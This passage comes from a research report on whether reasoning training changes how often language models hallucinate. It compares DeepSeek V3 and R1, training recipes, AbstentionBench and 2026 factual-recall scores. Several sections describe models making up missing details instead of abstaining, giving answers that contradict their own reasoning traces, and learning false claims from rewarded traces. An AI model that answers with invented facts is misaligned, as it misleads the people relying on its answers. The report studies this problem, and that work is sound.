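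The programmer Simon Willison (2025) doubted that the PersonQA result deserved the "dozens of headlines" it got, and noted that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test. A more basic problem is that o1 and o3 both reason, so the gap between them can't be the effect of reasoning. One of the news reports, *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025), quoted PersonQA hallucination rates of 30% for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-4.5, two models that don't reason. The rate for o1 was lower than both, and the rate for o3 was higher.

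Models can differ this much in their willingness to answer for reasons other than reasoning training. Jung and Gonen asked models what made-up terms mean. Of two Llama 3 models without reasoning training, the one with 8 billion parameters invented a meaning for 26% of the terms and the one with 70 billion did so for 51%.

### One pair of models with opposite results

DeepSeek's comparison is better controlled than OpenAI's because V3 and R1 share a base model. They have the same size and learned from the same original text, and differ only in their later training. DeepSeek ran the two SimpleQA tests below. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran TriviaQA on the same two models in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, and Li and Ng (2025) ran the other three tests on them in *The Hallucination Dilemma*.

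| Share of right or truthful answers | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 24.9% | 30.1% | +5.2 |
| TriviaQA | 76.8% | 79.0% | +2.2 |
| Chinese SimpleQA | 68.0% | 63.7% | −4.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.0% | 45.2% | −7.8 |
| HalluQA (in Chinese) | 59.1% | 51.1% | −8.0 |
| HaluEval | 70.6% | 51.8% | −18.8 |

Someone could therefore cite R1 as evidence for either side. But R1 may be better at recalling facts and worse at rejecting falsehoods, since its clearest losses are on tests that don't measure plain recall. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, and HaluEval asks a model which of two candidate answers is correct.

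The HaluEval scores are also hard to trust. Guessing would score 50%, yet the reasoning model QwQ-32B scored 29.6% and a small distilled version of R1 scored 11.6%. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored below chance, at 38.4%. A model that understood the task could hardly score so far below chance, so many of these "hallucinations" may be answers in a format the grader didn't accept. OpenAI's models also show the opposite pattern, with o1 beating GPT-4o on all three of Li and Ng's tests by 3 to 8 points.

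Li and Ng read 200 of the HaluEval questions that V3 got right and R1 got wrong. Most of the errors followed from a false step in the reasoning trace. In other cases, the trace was right but the final answer contradicted it, or R1 reached the right answer and then changed it to a wrong one as it kept reasoning. Because V3 got every sampled question right, the sample can't show how often reasoning corrected V3's mistakes.

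Guo and colleagues also published scores for the intermediate versions of R1 and for R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning without first learning to imitate example traces.

| Version | Main training behind it | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 30.3% | 66.4% |
| Dev1 | A small set of example traces | 17.8% | 58.8% |
| Dev2 | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | 28.2% | 64.2% |
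| Dev3 | Many more examples, including ordinary answers | 24.9% | 66.9% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 30.1% | 63.7% |

All five versions started from the same base model and probably stored much the same facts, yet their SimpleQA scores range from 18% to 30%. Later training evidently has a large effect on whether a model recalls a fact it has stored. In English, scores were higher after both rounds of reinforcement learning, by 10 and 5 points. In Chinese, the score was 3 points lower after the final round. The tables count only correct answers, so R1 may have declined to answer more often in Chinese without recalling any less.

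### Three training recipes

Yao and colleagues proposed that the training method determines whether reasoning training makes a model less reliable at recalling facts. They compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts, grouping the reasoning models by whether developers had trained them on example traces, with reinforcement learning, or with both in that order.

| Recipe | Models | Change on SimpleQA (points) | Change on TriviaQA (points) |
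|---|---|---|---|
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | 4 | +0.6 to +4.7 | +2.2 to +4.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3 | −3.8 to +0.6 | −29.9 to −5.6 |
| Examples only | 5 | −5.0 to +0.1 | −16.0 to +1.7 |

R1-Zero, whose reasoning training was only reinforcement learning, doesn't fit the apparent pattern, because it matched R1 and beat V3 on SimpleQA. The three models in the middle row are much smaller, with 7 to 32 billion parameters compared with 671 billion, so their losses may come from how well their developers ran the training.

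The rows also use different baselines. Three of the four gains in the top row are over models that developers had already tuned to follow instructions or chat, while the other two rows use base models without such tuning. If that tuning lowers recall scores, for instance by teaching a model to abstain, the top row's gains would look larger than they would against base models. GLM-4-Z1-32B, the one top-row model that Yao and colleagues compared with its base, still gained 0.6 and 2.7 points. For the hybrid Qwen3-32B, they compared its two modes, not two kinds of training.

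To explain the losses, they looked for two faults in the wrong answers. One is flaw repetition, in which a model keeps circling the same mistaken thought, sometimes until it runs out of room. The other is a mismatch between trace and answer. In one example, a trace about who founded the Red Hot Peppers settled on Freddie Keppard, and the model then answered Fred Hager. (Yao and colleagues list Keppard as correct, but the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.)

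| Share of wrong TriviaQA answers | Flaw repetition | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B (examples, then reinforcement learning) | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | 14.7% | 4.3% |
| A distilled Qwen model (examples only) | 17.9% | 1.7% |

Both faults are more common in the models with incomplete recipes, but they account for a minority of errors in all three models. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, so its two faults together affected at most 12.5% of all questions. Its accuracy had fallen by 20.1 points, so even if the faults caused every one of those errors, over a third of the loss would remain unexplained. Yao and colleagues also count looping without ever answering as hallucination, but it isn't hallucination in this report's sense.

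The paper measured confidence by asking each question ten times and counting how often the most common answer appeared. By this measure, calibration error fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B but rose from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B, which learned from examples only, and from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. The paper also reports that internal representations of uncertainty get worse in the models with incomplete training recipes. That result is unusable as published because nine of the ten accuracies in the table are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, probably through a copying error.

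Li and Ng offer a theory of why reinforcement learning might cause errors. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and only right answers earn a reward. Most attempts then teach it nothing, and the occasional success produces a large jump. The noise in the learning signal, relative to its average, is

√((1 − *p*) / *p*)

which is 1 when *p* is 50% and about 10 when *p* is 1%. Training on hard questions is therefore unstable. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep trying varied answers in order to find the right one, which leaves room for invention, and that a model which always gives the same wrong answer never receives a reward that would change it.

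All this is plausible, but the last point explains only why an error would survive training, not why there would be more errors afterwards. The theory also doesn't fit the results for R1-Zero, even though that model was trained in exactly the way the theory describes. When Li and Ng added a reward for each supported statement in the trace, their models improved on all three tests, which suggests that the choice of reward matters more than the use of reinforcement learning.

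### Questions without an answer

Reasoning training may also change how readily a model abstains. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer outright. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight. A small Llama model judged whether each response abstained, and was right on 88% of a human-labelled sample.

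A distilled R1 and s1.1 are reasoning models built from Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-32B, respectively. The reasoning models abstained when they should have 24% less on average than the original models. They did worse even on mathematics and science questions with the context removed, although reasoning training concentrates on those subjects. They often made up the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

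A second comparison uses Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Training on examples and then on human preferences mostly improved abstention, but the last stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, made it worse. Since each stage starts from the model produced by the one before, this is good evidence that the reward itself can discourage abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument about scoring predicts.

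When the judge read the reasoning traces as well as the final answers, it found more statements of uncertainty, but the models still gave definitive answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution and still don't abstain. The habit is partly reversible, since a system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them much more likely to decline answerable questions.

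It's less clear how far this carries over to recall. Nobody can answer a dosage question that omits the patient's weight, whereas a question about an obscure birthday has an answer that the model doesn't know. The closest category in AbstentionBench is questions whose answers nobody knows, and the leading models generally did well on these. Allowing s1.1 more reasoning tokens lowered its abstention rate on one set of mathematics problems and left it unchanged on another, and changing o1's effort setting had mixed results.

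### False statements learned from rewarded traces

Training could also make recall worse by teaching a model its own mistakes. When a reasoning trace ends in the right answer, ordinary reinforcement learning makes everything in it more likely, including any false statements. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a trace that claims Everest is in Arizona, retracts the claim, and arrives at the correct answer, Mount Everest.

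They trained six open models on 3,609 TriviaQA questions and, separately, on the same number of questions about stories and articles that the models had studied first. The experiment worked as follows:

1. GPT-4.1-mini picked out a false claim from a trace that had ended in a right answer and so earned a reward.
2. It turned the claim into a multiple-choice question, with the claim as one option and three plausible alternatives.
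3. The researchers put the question to copies of the model saved before and after that trace was rewarded, and measured how much more often the later copies chose the claim.
4. They did the same with false claims from traces on questions that were never used in training.

On average, the models became 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose a false claim from a rewarded trace. The increase was 0.2 points for the untrained questions. The effect appeared in every model on both sets of questions, ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 points, and persisted through a second round of training.

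On TriviaQA, the models learned claims they had retracted as strongly as claims they had let stand, to within 0.2 points. Exploring a wrong idea and then abandoning it is useful in mathematics, but in factual recall it trains the model on extra false sentences.

The effect was largest for hard questions, probably because of how GRPO scales rewards. When only one of eight attempts is right, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.38 for each right attempt when seven are right. A false claim in the single right attempt is therefore reinforced seven times as strongly. The model also knows least about these hard questions.

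The models also rejected the claims less often after training with the reward. When Atmakuru and Goyal made "None of the above" the correct option, the models chose it 7.2 percentage points less often than before the training. The largest drop was for Qwen3-30B-A3B on the stories, from 41.6% to 24.0%.

An increase of five points for a single false claim is modest, but such claims are common. GPT-4.1-mini flagged between 27% and 46% of the sentences in the TriviaQA traces as containing one. The same kind of training still improved the models' answers overall. After two rounds, accuracy on new questions had risen by 3.2 points on TriviaQA and 8.9 points on the stories. The training may, however, have made the models less reliable on other facts that were not tested.

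There are two reasons to be cautious about the size of the effect. First, picking a claim from a list is easier than producing it unprompted, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, although the models also became much more likely to generate the claims after the reward. Second, the control claims came from questions the models had not been trained on, so some of the difference could come from practising a topic, regardless of the reward. False claims from unrewarded traces on the same questions would have been a better control.

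In this kind of harm, the false claim is in the model's weights, so it could appear in a direct answer as easily as after 3,000 tokens of reasoning. Trace length matters during training, when longer traces expose the model to more false claims. Developers could avoid the problem by rewarding only accurate traces, but it's hard to say whether a trace that states a falsehood and then corrects it should count as accurate.

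### Factual scores in 2026

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall across professional subjects, provides the most current data. Artificial Analysis, the company that runs it, publishes each model's accuracy and an index equal to the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining carries no penalty. Accuracy minus the index gives the percentage of wrong answers, and the remaining responses are abstentions. The limits in the last two rows are based on those models' index scores and the fact that their accuracy is at most 66%, the third-highest published score.

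| AA-Omniscience, 2026 | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra-high effort (spring) | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (spring) | 55% | 22% | 23% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum effort (autumn) | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort (autumn) | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort (autumn) | at most 66% | at most 12% | at least 22% |

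All of these models reason, and they differ far more in wrong answers than in right ones. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about the same number of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave 15 more wrong answers per hundred questions. Two versions of one model can also differ this way. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 56%, a point higher than its successor's, but The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* put its index at 13, which implies that it answered about 43% of questions incorrectly. Google roughly halved the errors in the next version with almost no change in how much the model could recall.

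Reasoning models have also improved quickly. In the first results The Decoder reported, Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of 40 models, with 13, and only four scored above zero. By autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis had given Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54. But newer releases aren't always more cautious. In Jung and Gonen's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash invented a meaning for 33% of made-up terms, Gemini 3.5 Flash for 37% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 42%.

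A low hallucination rate alone doesn't show that a model recalls facts well. In one Artificial Analysis ranking, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Given its size, it presumably didn't know the answers to most of the test and declined to answer almost all of those questions.

A few models appear in these rankings at two effort settings. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-5.5 got 57% right at extra-high effort and 56% at high, and Claude Fable 5.1 got 68% at maximum effort and 67% at extra-high. GPT-6 Astra's index was 43 at extra-high effort and 44 at high. These differences of about one point are consistent with the flat accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found in older models, but the comparisons cover only the top effort settings, where models already reason at length. The Claude scores also mix two models, because another model answers some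 of the questions given to Fable. When Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the older Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions.
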